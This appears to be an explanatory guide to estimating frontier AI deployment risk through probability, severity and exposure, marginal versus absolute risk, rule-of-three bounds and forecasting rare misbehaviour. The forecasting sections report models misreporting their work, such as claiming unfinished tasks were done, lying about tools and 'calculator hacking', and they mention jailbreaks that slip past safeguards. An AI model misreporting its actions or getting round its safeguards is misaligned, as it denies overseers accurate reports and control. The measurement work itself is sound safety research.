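# How to estimate and add up the risk of a frontier AI deployment: probability, severity and exposure

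## What probability, severity and exposure mean for an AI deployment

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the tools, interfaces and safeguards around it. A deployment makes that system available to a given set of users, with given tools and safeguards, for a given period. Estimating the risk of a deployment means working out how much harm it is likely to cause and how much worse the harm could be.

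Most of the methods come from older fields. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, US nuclear analysts broke reactor accidents down into chains of smaller failures and put a probability on each. Banks do something similar with loans. The practice is new in AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but it does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have no consensus on what those methods are.

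Nearly every method uses three terms. Probability is the chance that a stated harmful event happens, and it needs a unit, such as per message, per attempt, per user or per year. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, measured in deaths, dollars or another stated unit. Exposure is the number of people, messages, accounts or systems that the harm could reach.

### Why a capability score is not a risk

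Most published safety figures for AI systems measure what a model can do, or how often it refuses a request, rather than risk. They usually come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

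A model that can write working malware is a source of danger, but how much damage follows depends on who can use the model, how many of them try, and what defences they meet. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean to illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Similarly, the same AI model poses a different risk with ten thousand vetted users behind a strict filter than with web access and open sign-up. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, accordingly define risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period, not as a property of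 the model alone.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) observes that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good example. The company writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk areas, yet its "risk tiers" largely describe what a model can do. A model reaches the middle tier for cyberattacks when it gives small organisations substantial help in scaling up their operations. That description stays the same whether a thousand people or fifty million can use the model. OpenAI does weigh the scale and probability of harm separately, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's method of risk modelling a score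 of 9% and criticised the developer for giving very little detail on how it determined probability or severity.

Differences in exposure can make one risk much larger than another even when a model's failure rates for the two are similar. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 81% of test requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Requests for sexual content are roughly seven times as common there, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about 11.5 per thousand messages, compared with 1.2 for violence and extremism. These figures are for unwanted content, which leads to harm only if further events follow.

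The researchers used one such chain to estimate the annual cost of copyright claims against a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries use a known jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Roughly 1% of those succeed, about one success in a thousand leads to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these five numbers gives around $10,000 a year. Only the success rate came from the benchmark. The other four numbers came from user logs, court records and assumptions. The researchers had no data on the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they used the overall jailbreak rate instead.

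### Three questions and a product

In place of a score, Kaplan and Garrick asked three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer to the first is a scenario, which for an AI deployment is one specified chain of events from the system to a harm. Each scenario gets a probability and a consequence, and the risk is the complete list:

R = {(scenario, probability, consequence)}, for every scenario

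Without the probabilities, the table is just a list of hazards. Any real list is incomplete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a final row called "other", with its own probability, for whatever the analysts failed to think of.

They also distinguished two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the measurable outcome of repeated trials. A probability, in their sense, is a degree of belief, which people need precisely when data are scarce. Assessing an AI deployment requires both. A developer can measure how often bad messages occur by sampling a few million and counting. The chance that the whole deployment goes badly wrong has to be a degree of belief, because nobody can release the same system a thousand times and count the failures.

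Exposure does not appear among the three questions. Safety standards leave it out as well: they express the level of risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out. The number of people affected then has to go into one of the other two entries. For a product with millions of users it is worth pulling out, because exposure is the factor that a developer knows best and can change fastest, by releasing to fewer people. For a single scenario, this gives the basic product formula:

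expected harm per year = exposure per year × probability per unit of exposure × severity per event

The units in a risk estimate must cancel. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the simplest case, where a probability per year times a damage in euros equals a risk in euros per year. If any other unit is left over, someone has omitted a factor or counted one twice.

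### An invented deployment

A hypothetical chat assistant has 50 million users, who together send 500 million messages a day. All its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates for any real system.

Harm A is bad advice. One message in a million gives a user harmful advice, 1% of those messages cause a financial loss, and the mean loss is $20,000.

- 500 million messages a day × 365 days = 182.5 billion messages a year
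- × 1 harmful message per million = 182,500 harmful messages a year
- × 1 loss per 100 harmful messages = 1,825 losses a year
- × $20,000 per loss = $36.5 million a year

That is five losses a day, or 73 cents per user per year. The unit of the first probability matters. If "one in a million" had meant per user per year, the same deployment would produce 50 harmful messages a year instead of 182,500. A safety claim that gives the rate without the unit could mean either.

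Harm B is AI-assisted cyberattack. Suppose that 200 criminal groups or individuals use the assistant for attacks, that each makes 5 attempts a year, and that 2% of attempts succeed. Then 200 × 5 × 0.02 = 20 attacks succeed each year. Losses vary widely from one attack to another, so multiplying 20 by a mean loss would be misleading. Exposure here is the number of attackers and attempts, not the number of users, because almost none of the 50 million users are attackers.

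This follows Murray and colleagues, who multiply the frequency of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the resulting harm. Other schemes, such as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) in cybersecurity, divide the same risk into different factors. The Basel rules for bank capital treat exposure, the amount a borrower owes at default, as a separate factor. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply that split to AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, and call the exposure factor "blast radius". Wisakanto and colleagues, in a 2025 proposal for AI, multiply three probabilities and grade severity on a separate scale that runs up to global catastrophe.

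| Scheme | Factors | Where exposure sits |
|---|---|---|
| Basel rules for bank loans | probability of default × share lost × amount owed | separate factor |
| Nagaraj and Lee, for AI agents | probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius | separate factor |
| Murray and colleagues, for AI misuse | frequency (actors × attempts) × probability of success × harm | inside frequency |
| FAIR, as Jackson and colleagues describe it | threat event frequency, vulnerability, loss magnitude | mostly inside frequency |
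| Wisakanto and colleagues, for AI | P(capability exists) × P(misuse) × P(harm), with severity graded separately | inside severity |

Probability, severity and exposure can be defined in different ways, and mixing valid definitions leads to errors. If a severity figure already covers every victim of an attack, multiplying it by the number of potential victims counts exposure twice. Two estimates of "probability" may also differ a thousandfold because one is per attempt and the other per year.

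Harm C is a single fault that hits many users at once, such as a faulty update that reaches every account on the same morning. It has no numbers yet because multiplying them together, as with harm A, would hide its most important feature, which is that many users are harmed at the same time.

### When the average misleads

Expected harm is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 1% chance each year of losing $1 million has an expected harm of $10,000 a year, although the loss in any single year is either zero or $1 million. Banerjee and Raju define risk as this average. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, Harm A has an expected harm of $36.5 million a year, the same as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $36.5 billion catastrophe,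 but few people would call the two equally acceptable.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each amount of harm, the chance of reaching or passing it in a given period. This chance is usually called an exceedance probability. The chance of more than $10 million of harm in a year is 0.1% for the catastrophe and close to 100% for harm A. At $1 billion, it is still 0.1% for the catastrophe but close to zero for harm A, provided that harm A's losses are separate and none of them is huge. The two curves cross, so neither risk is bigger at every amount of harm. The dispute over definitions matters less than it may seem, because anyone who has the curve can calculate the average from it, though not the reverse. An estimate for a large deployment should give both.

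There are two conditions in which the average, and the product of averages behind it, is a particularly poor guide.

One is a heavy tail, a distribution in which very large values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. If nineteen thefts cost $1,000 each and the twentieth costs $10 million, the mean is about $500,000, which is far from the cost of any single theft. Someone who had seen only the first nineteen would have estimated the mean at $1,000. Harm B has a heavy tail.

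The copyright calculation has the same problem with real data. Yu and colleagues used $31,591, the middle of 202 US awards on a logarithmic scale. The range within two standard deviations of that value is $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on that scale, their mean is about $400,000. An expected liability needs the mean, so the answer should be nearer $130,000 a year than $10,000. The researchers meant to show typical conditions and an order of magnitude, but the heavy tail makes the average loss more than ten times the typical one.

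The other condition is a common cause, a single fault or event that harms many users at the same time. Suppose 1,000 users each face a 1% chance of harm in a year. If the harms are independent, about ten users are harmed each year, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If the harm instead comes from one shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and affects all 1,000 users, the average is still ten a year, but all the harm falls in about one year in 100, when every user is harmed. Users of one AI system share a model, its safeguards and its updates, so their risks cannot be fully independent, and adding users does not spread the risk as it would for an insurer with many unrelated customers.

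In that example, the average was at least correct. But multiplying the separate averages can give the wrong expected loss if the event that makes harm more likely also makes it larger or helps it reach further, which bankers call wrong-way risk. An attacker who takes over an AI agent may make it act harmfully, suppress the alarms and gain access to more accounts at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of such attacks, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figure 2.1 doesn't apply to any real system, but the product was too low because the factors rose together.

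## Choosing the harms, the unit, the period and the comparison

The estimate of 20 successful attacks a year for harm B depends on choices made before any arithmetic. These were to consider only criminals, count each success as one regardless of the damage, cover one company's assistant for one year, and include attacks that would have happened without the assistant. Other defensible choices give 200 attacks, one, or none from the same facts.

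### Which harms go on the list

Most developers start from harms that people already discuss. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists four features that bring a risk into a company's safety framework: AI makes the risk worse than existing tools do, the damage could be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. In practice, these criteria select weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act against human intentions. They are reasonable for deciding where to put the strictest controls, but a poor guide to the full range of harms a deployment might cause. Harm A would not meet them because its losses are small and separate, even though they add up to $36.5 million a year.

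Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the system instead. Their method, which borrows from nuclear and aerospace engineering, takes assessors through a taxonomy with four headings:

- capabilities, such as planning or writing code
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in software vulnerabilities
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and settings that let the system act
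- impact domains, the parts of individual life, society or nature where harm lands

For each entry, the assessors imagine that item at its highest plausible level and hold everything else fixed. For harm B, an assistant that only writes text might leave each criminal group at five attempts a year. If the same assistant can run code and browse the web unattended, the number of attempts may no longer depend on how many people the group has. The assessors also consider whether the system could succeed at something nobody wanted or fail at something people relied on. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from unwanted successes, which ordinary accuracy tests are not designed to catch. The assessors then consider pairs of entries, since logical skill, security knowledge and privileged access may each be harmless alone.

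They then turn each hazard into a scenario by tracing a path in both directions. Working forwards, they start from a capability and ask what it could lead to. For harm B, the path runs from skill at finding software flaws, through a break-in, to a company losing its data. Working backwards, they start from the damage and ask what could have caused it. A company can also lose its data because its own honest programmers used the assistant carelessly and shipped insecure code. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar path, in which careless developers create weaknesses that automated attacks later exploit. The estimate for harm B is based on 200 criminal groups and leaves this path out. If careless code led to ten more successful attacks a year, the true total would be 30, and refining the original three numbers would not reveal the extra ten.

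Picking scenarios by familiarity misses these cases, as well as harms that never look like an accident. For example, a small bias in medical advice, repeated by many hospitals that use similar models, can disadvantage a whole group of patients without any single case standing out. A list of familiar scenarios therefore tends to give a total that is too low, and the total doesn't show that anything is missing.

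The systematic search takes a lot of time and expertise, and it trades depth for breadth. Assessors may also anchor on the examples in the taxonomy. When the paper appeared, its workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues left it to later studies to measure how well it covers the hazards. Even a thorough list needs the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick added.

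### What to count

Harm B adds almost nothing to a count of deaths, because most criminal attacks on companies kill nobody. A dollar total would include the losses from these attacks, but $1 million taken from one bank would count the same as $1 million taken from a hundred pensioners, and deaths could be included only by assigning them a dollar value.

A scale of levels also puts a price on a death, but implicitly. Wisakanto and colleagues use six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the second at 20 deaths or $200 million, and the third at 700 deaths or $7 billion. Anyone who uses these three levels is treating one death as equal to $10 million of damage. The fourth starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which lowers the price to $1 million per death, perhaps because a zero is missing. A scale of levels can also leave out small harms that repeat. If each of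 the 20 attacks in harm B cost $5 million, none would reach the lowest level, although together they would cost $100 million a year.

Two US states have written a severity cut-off into law. California's SB 53, in the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

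- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

An amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) gave the state's RAISE Act the same definition. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

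The threshold of 50 people is a convention. An earlier version of the California bill, which an Assembly committee analysed, set it at 100. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

The "single incident" requirement excludes more harm than the numerical threshold does. Twenty separate attacks in a year that cost $900 million each would total $18 billion, but none would meet the threshold. A thousand deaths after bad medical advice wouldn't meet it either if they happened one at a time. Harm B is also excluded because the cyberattack clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human supervision, and the criminals in harm B direct the assistant themselves. On a plain reading, their attacks don't count at any size, so the answer for harm B is zero.

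Both laws also cover some smaller events through a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control, or a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), that injures or kills even one person. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

The cut-off suits its purpose of deciding which risks large developers must assess and disclose. It also suits research on single large events. Stephen Casper and co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center used it to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident, as Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. But using it to estimate the total harm of a deployment would leave out nearly all of harm A and harm B.

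### Over what period, and for whom

The risk of harm B can be stated as a 2% chance of success per attempt, 20 successes a year, or 100 over five years if nothing changes. AI developers have no agreed unit for stating risk, but other industries do. US aviation rules limit certain failures per flight-hour, and the UK nuclear regulator limits the risk of death per plant-year.

It is a large assumption that nothing will change in five years of AI development. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors write down both the period, such as one year or five, and the versions that the estimate covers, from a single build to a whole product series with its expected successors. The period and the versions need to match. A five-year estimate for a build that the company will replace in six months describes a deployment that won't happen. If assessors instead make a separate estimate for each build, nobody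 adds up the risk across releases.

Someone also has to decide where the deployment ends. Other companies build products on frontier models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little practical guidance on where to draw the boundary when they do. Suppose that 60 of the 200 criminal groups reach the assistant through another firm's app. If the developer leaves them out, 140 groups remain and its estimate for harm B falls from 20 successful attacks a year to 14. If the other firm leaves them out as well, the remaining six attacks a year appear in neither firm's estimate.

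The same gap appears on a larger scale when a limit applies to each model separately. Suppose a rule allows each assistant to cause up to 25 successful attacks a year, and ten companies run similar assistants, each used by a different 200 criminal groups. Each assistant causes 20 attacks a year, which is within the limit, but together they cause 200.

With rare catastrophes the sum is less obvious, because probabilities don't simply add. If each of ten models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

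1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% in a year

and, over ten years, 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. To hold the joint chance at 1% a year, each model would have to stay near 0.1%. That share would shrink with every new entrant, and some authority would have to hand the shares out. The two state laws do not attempt this. They define catastrophic risk for one developer's model and one incident at a time.

### Compared with what

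All the figures so far are absolute, meaning they include all the harm that occurs with the system in use. Marginal risk is only the part of that harm that the system adds. Calculating it requires describing a world without the system, and there is more than one way to describe that world.

Suppose that with no AI at all, the 200 groups would still make their 1,000 attempts a year but succeed in only 1% of them, which gives 10 attacks a year. Now suppose that only this assistant disappears, and the groups switch to a rival assistant and succeed in 1.9% of attempts. That gives 19 attacks a year.

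| Comparison for harm B | Successful attacks a year without the assistant | Attacks that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (absolute risk) | not needed | 20 |
| A world without AI assistants | 10 | 10 |
| A world where rival assistants remain | 19 | 1 |

The argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. Withholding the assistant cannot prevent attacks that would happen anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probability of a rare disaster. There is precedent in European transport, where a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

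*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, provided the increase is expressed as a number of events or deaths, not a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that would not exist without AI, such as a system that escapes human control, marginal risk equals total risk as long as the comparison is a world without AI.

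The argument for using absolute risk is that victims suffer the full harm. An absolute figure also doesn't improve when other companies behave badly. In the table, the assistant's marginal score drops from 10 to 1 because rivals have released theirs, although neither the assistant nor the number of attacks when it is deployed has changed.

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models as a baseline, which is the more forgiving comparison. Under its framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

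The reasoning holds only if attackers can switch freely and the company knows how strong its rival's safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know this, because they keep many safeguards confidential and struggle to evaluate even their own. Free switching is plausible for harm B, where criminals look for the weakest tool. It fails for harm A because people don't seek out bad financial advice, so a second careless assistant harms people whom the first never reached.

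A broader objection is that every developer can call its own addition small. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk and none crosses a limit, but the total keeps rising. In the example of the ten assistants, there are 200 successful attacks a year with all ten in use and there would be 100 with no AI, so together they add 100. But each company compares the 200 with the number there would be if only its own assistant were removed, so it reports adding one attack. The ten reports sum to 10 and leave out the other 90.

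The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that marginal risk is an excuse for taking risks that nobody should accept, and gives the example of a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. One commenter replied that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The author answered with an example of three developers who are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total chance is 99.2% with all three and 96% without one of them, so that developer adds 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each developer's chance is 1% instead, the total is about 3% and one developer adds almost a third of it. The commenter's rule therefore holds for small, independent risks but fails when disaster is already likely. It also fails when attackers can switch tools,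 as in harm B, however small the risk is.

Defenders of marginal risk have a better reply: the small number is correct, because withdrawing one company's assistant would prevent only one attack a year. A company that holds to a fixed historical standard while others do not may lose business without making anyone much safer, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could sustain this without common standards. But this reply justifies only a single company's decision and doesn't address the combined risk from all companies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

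Since the two figures measure different things, an estimate should give both and name the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with one that already contains the riskiest models available. It recommends that they state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using all available models as the baseline, because poorly safeguarded ones are already widespread, and prefers ordinary tools such as internet search.

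Similarly, the California and New York laws exclude risks from information that people can already find in a comparable form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot.

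## Estimating how often the model itself misbehaves

The estimate for harm A starts from the rate at which the model gives users harmful advice, which is one message in a million. In a real deployment, someone has to measure that rate, preferably before release, which is hard because the rate is so small. A tester who reads 100,000 of the assistant's replies has a 90% chance of finding no harmful advice, yet at 500 million messages a day the assistant would give harmful advice 500 times a day. What people do with that advice has to be estimated separately.

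### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose each message has the same small chance p of a failure, and the messages are independent. One message goes well with probability 1 − p, and n messages in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is close to n × p. In the example, a failure with a one-in-a-trillion chance per message has a 0.05% chance of happening on any given day and about a 17% chance over a year's 182.5 billion messages. If the chance per message is one in a billion, those figures rise to 39% and practically 100%.

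Testers need the same formula in reverse. They have seen no failures in n messages and want to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to find the p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

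If a test of 1.3 million messages finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 1.3 million, or about one in 430,000. At 500 million messages a day, that bound allows up to about 1,150 failures a day. For harm A, this would mean losses of up to $84 million a year, more than twice the true figure. At harm A's true rate, 27% of tests of this size would find no failures.

When there are no failures in the test, the bound depends only on the size of the test, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate. For the same model, 10,000 clean messages would give a bound of 150,000 failures a day. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to 6.3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant fails less than once a day, a developer would need 1.5 billion clean messages, which is three days of traffic.

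Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that "zero events detected" means little until the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the software that grades the replies catches only half of the failures, the bound of 1,150 failures a day becomes 2,300. Repetition also raises the bound, to something closer to 11,500 a day if the 1.3 million messages are 130,000 different ones with ten near-copies of each. The rule also covers only messages of the kind tested, so a million clean replies to exam questions are no evidence about how the model answers someone who has just lost their savings.

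### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get the right kind of message is to take it from real users. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic to the current model, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
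2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each reply. The share of replies that it flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

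The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each of three earlier models. The data left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data.

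OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is excellent for most risk estimation, and few of the other numbers in a chain like the one for harm A will be as accurate.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Part of the gap comes from counting predictions of no change as misses. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist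 content, where the prompts had produced a failure rate of 0.0% every time and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays would be right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Still, it seems fair to count them, because a test that always returns zero can't forecast changes.

The other comparison was with the assumption that the new model misbehaves at the same rate as the old one. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replays would forecast better than this, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). For GPT-5.4, the replays did better in 11 of 20 categories, about what chance would give, and their average score was slightly worse. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer learns which categories those are only after release. A sensible developer would look at both the old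 model's rate and the replay forecast, and investigate when they disagree. For lying about tools, for example, the old model's rate was 65 per 100,000 replies, the replays forecast 198, and the actual rate was 207.

The timing also weakens the test a little. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later it found and corrected two errors that had favoured its method. The team reports all three versions, and in none of them did the method predict clearly better than the old model's rate.

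The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In the example deployment, the forecast rate would produce 8,500 cases a day and the real rate 176,000. The old model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been much closer.

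To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful replay should have reproduced the real rates, but for the worst categories it did not. Most of the error therefore came from the replay software, which differed from the system that serves real users, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it believes was the main difference. The fix is encouraging, but proving that it worked depends on forecasts for later models.

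In these experiments, OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the example, that threshold is 2,500 messages a day, so harm A, at 500 a day, would be too rare to measure. An even rarer failure, one that occurs once in ten million conversations, has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a run of a million.

The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new type once it appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With 700,000 conversations, that gives a threshold of about 1 in 35,000, or 14,300 messages a day in the example. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. It found calculator hacking in a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, but that is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

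Replays are harder for AI agents, because an agent acts on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the responses of the files and websites. When that model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a store of past responses, a third model was no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. OpenAI now uses simulated agent work in release decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is useful for comparing the two models but is weak evidence about rare events. By the rule of three,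 a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur in one task in 18,000.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations, and its estimates differed from the real rates by roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agent work than for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and most of its conversations are short chats without tools. An outside auditor can therefore use it to get a usable estimate for ordinary conversation, but it provides very little information about agents.

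### Forecasting from the worst queries

Counting failures discards information about how likely each query is to cause one. A model's replies are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal 4,999 times and a dangerous answer once. A tester who asks once and sees a refusal records a zero, just as they would for a query that could never get a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query makes the model produce a specified behaviour.

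A deployment with n queries has n elicitation probabilities, and the largest ones usually carry most of the risk. The aim is to forecast how large they will get among, say, 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 in which nothing went wrong. The procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, goes as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Turn each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but spreads out the very small values.
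3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, write down S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the top score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rare.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
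6. Turn the score back into a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, ln S falls in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that the Gumbel should apply here, but the main evidence is that the line fits their data reasonably well.

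The line has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the worst probability by a constant. Suppose that in an invented test the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again at every step:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
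|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 million | 32% | forecast |

A model that looked almost perfectly safe in testing would, on this forecast, meet a query that breaks it one time in ten once it had received 100,000 of them. (Anyone who wants to repeat the calculation should use the formula in step 5. The version printed in the paper has a sign error, and with these numbers it gives 99.96% in place of 10%.)

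The forecast is sensitive to its inputs because only ten points determine the line, and the highest point depends on which queries happened to be sampled. If the top query in 1,000 had a measured probability of 10^−5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to about 1%.

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line for two main quantities. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries, as in the table. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single reply:

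1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every message has the same p. The aggregate risk can be high even when each query's risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries carries a 1 in 50,000 risk, the aggregate risk is 86%.

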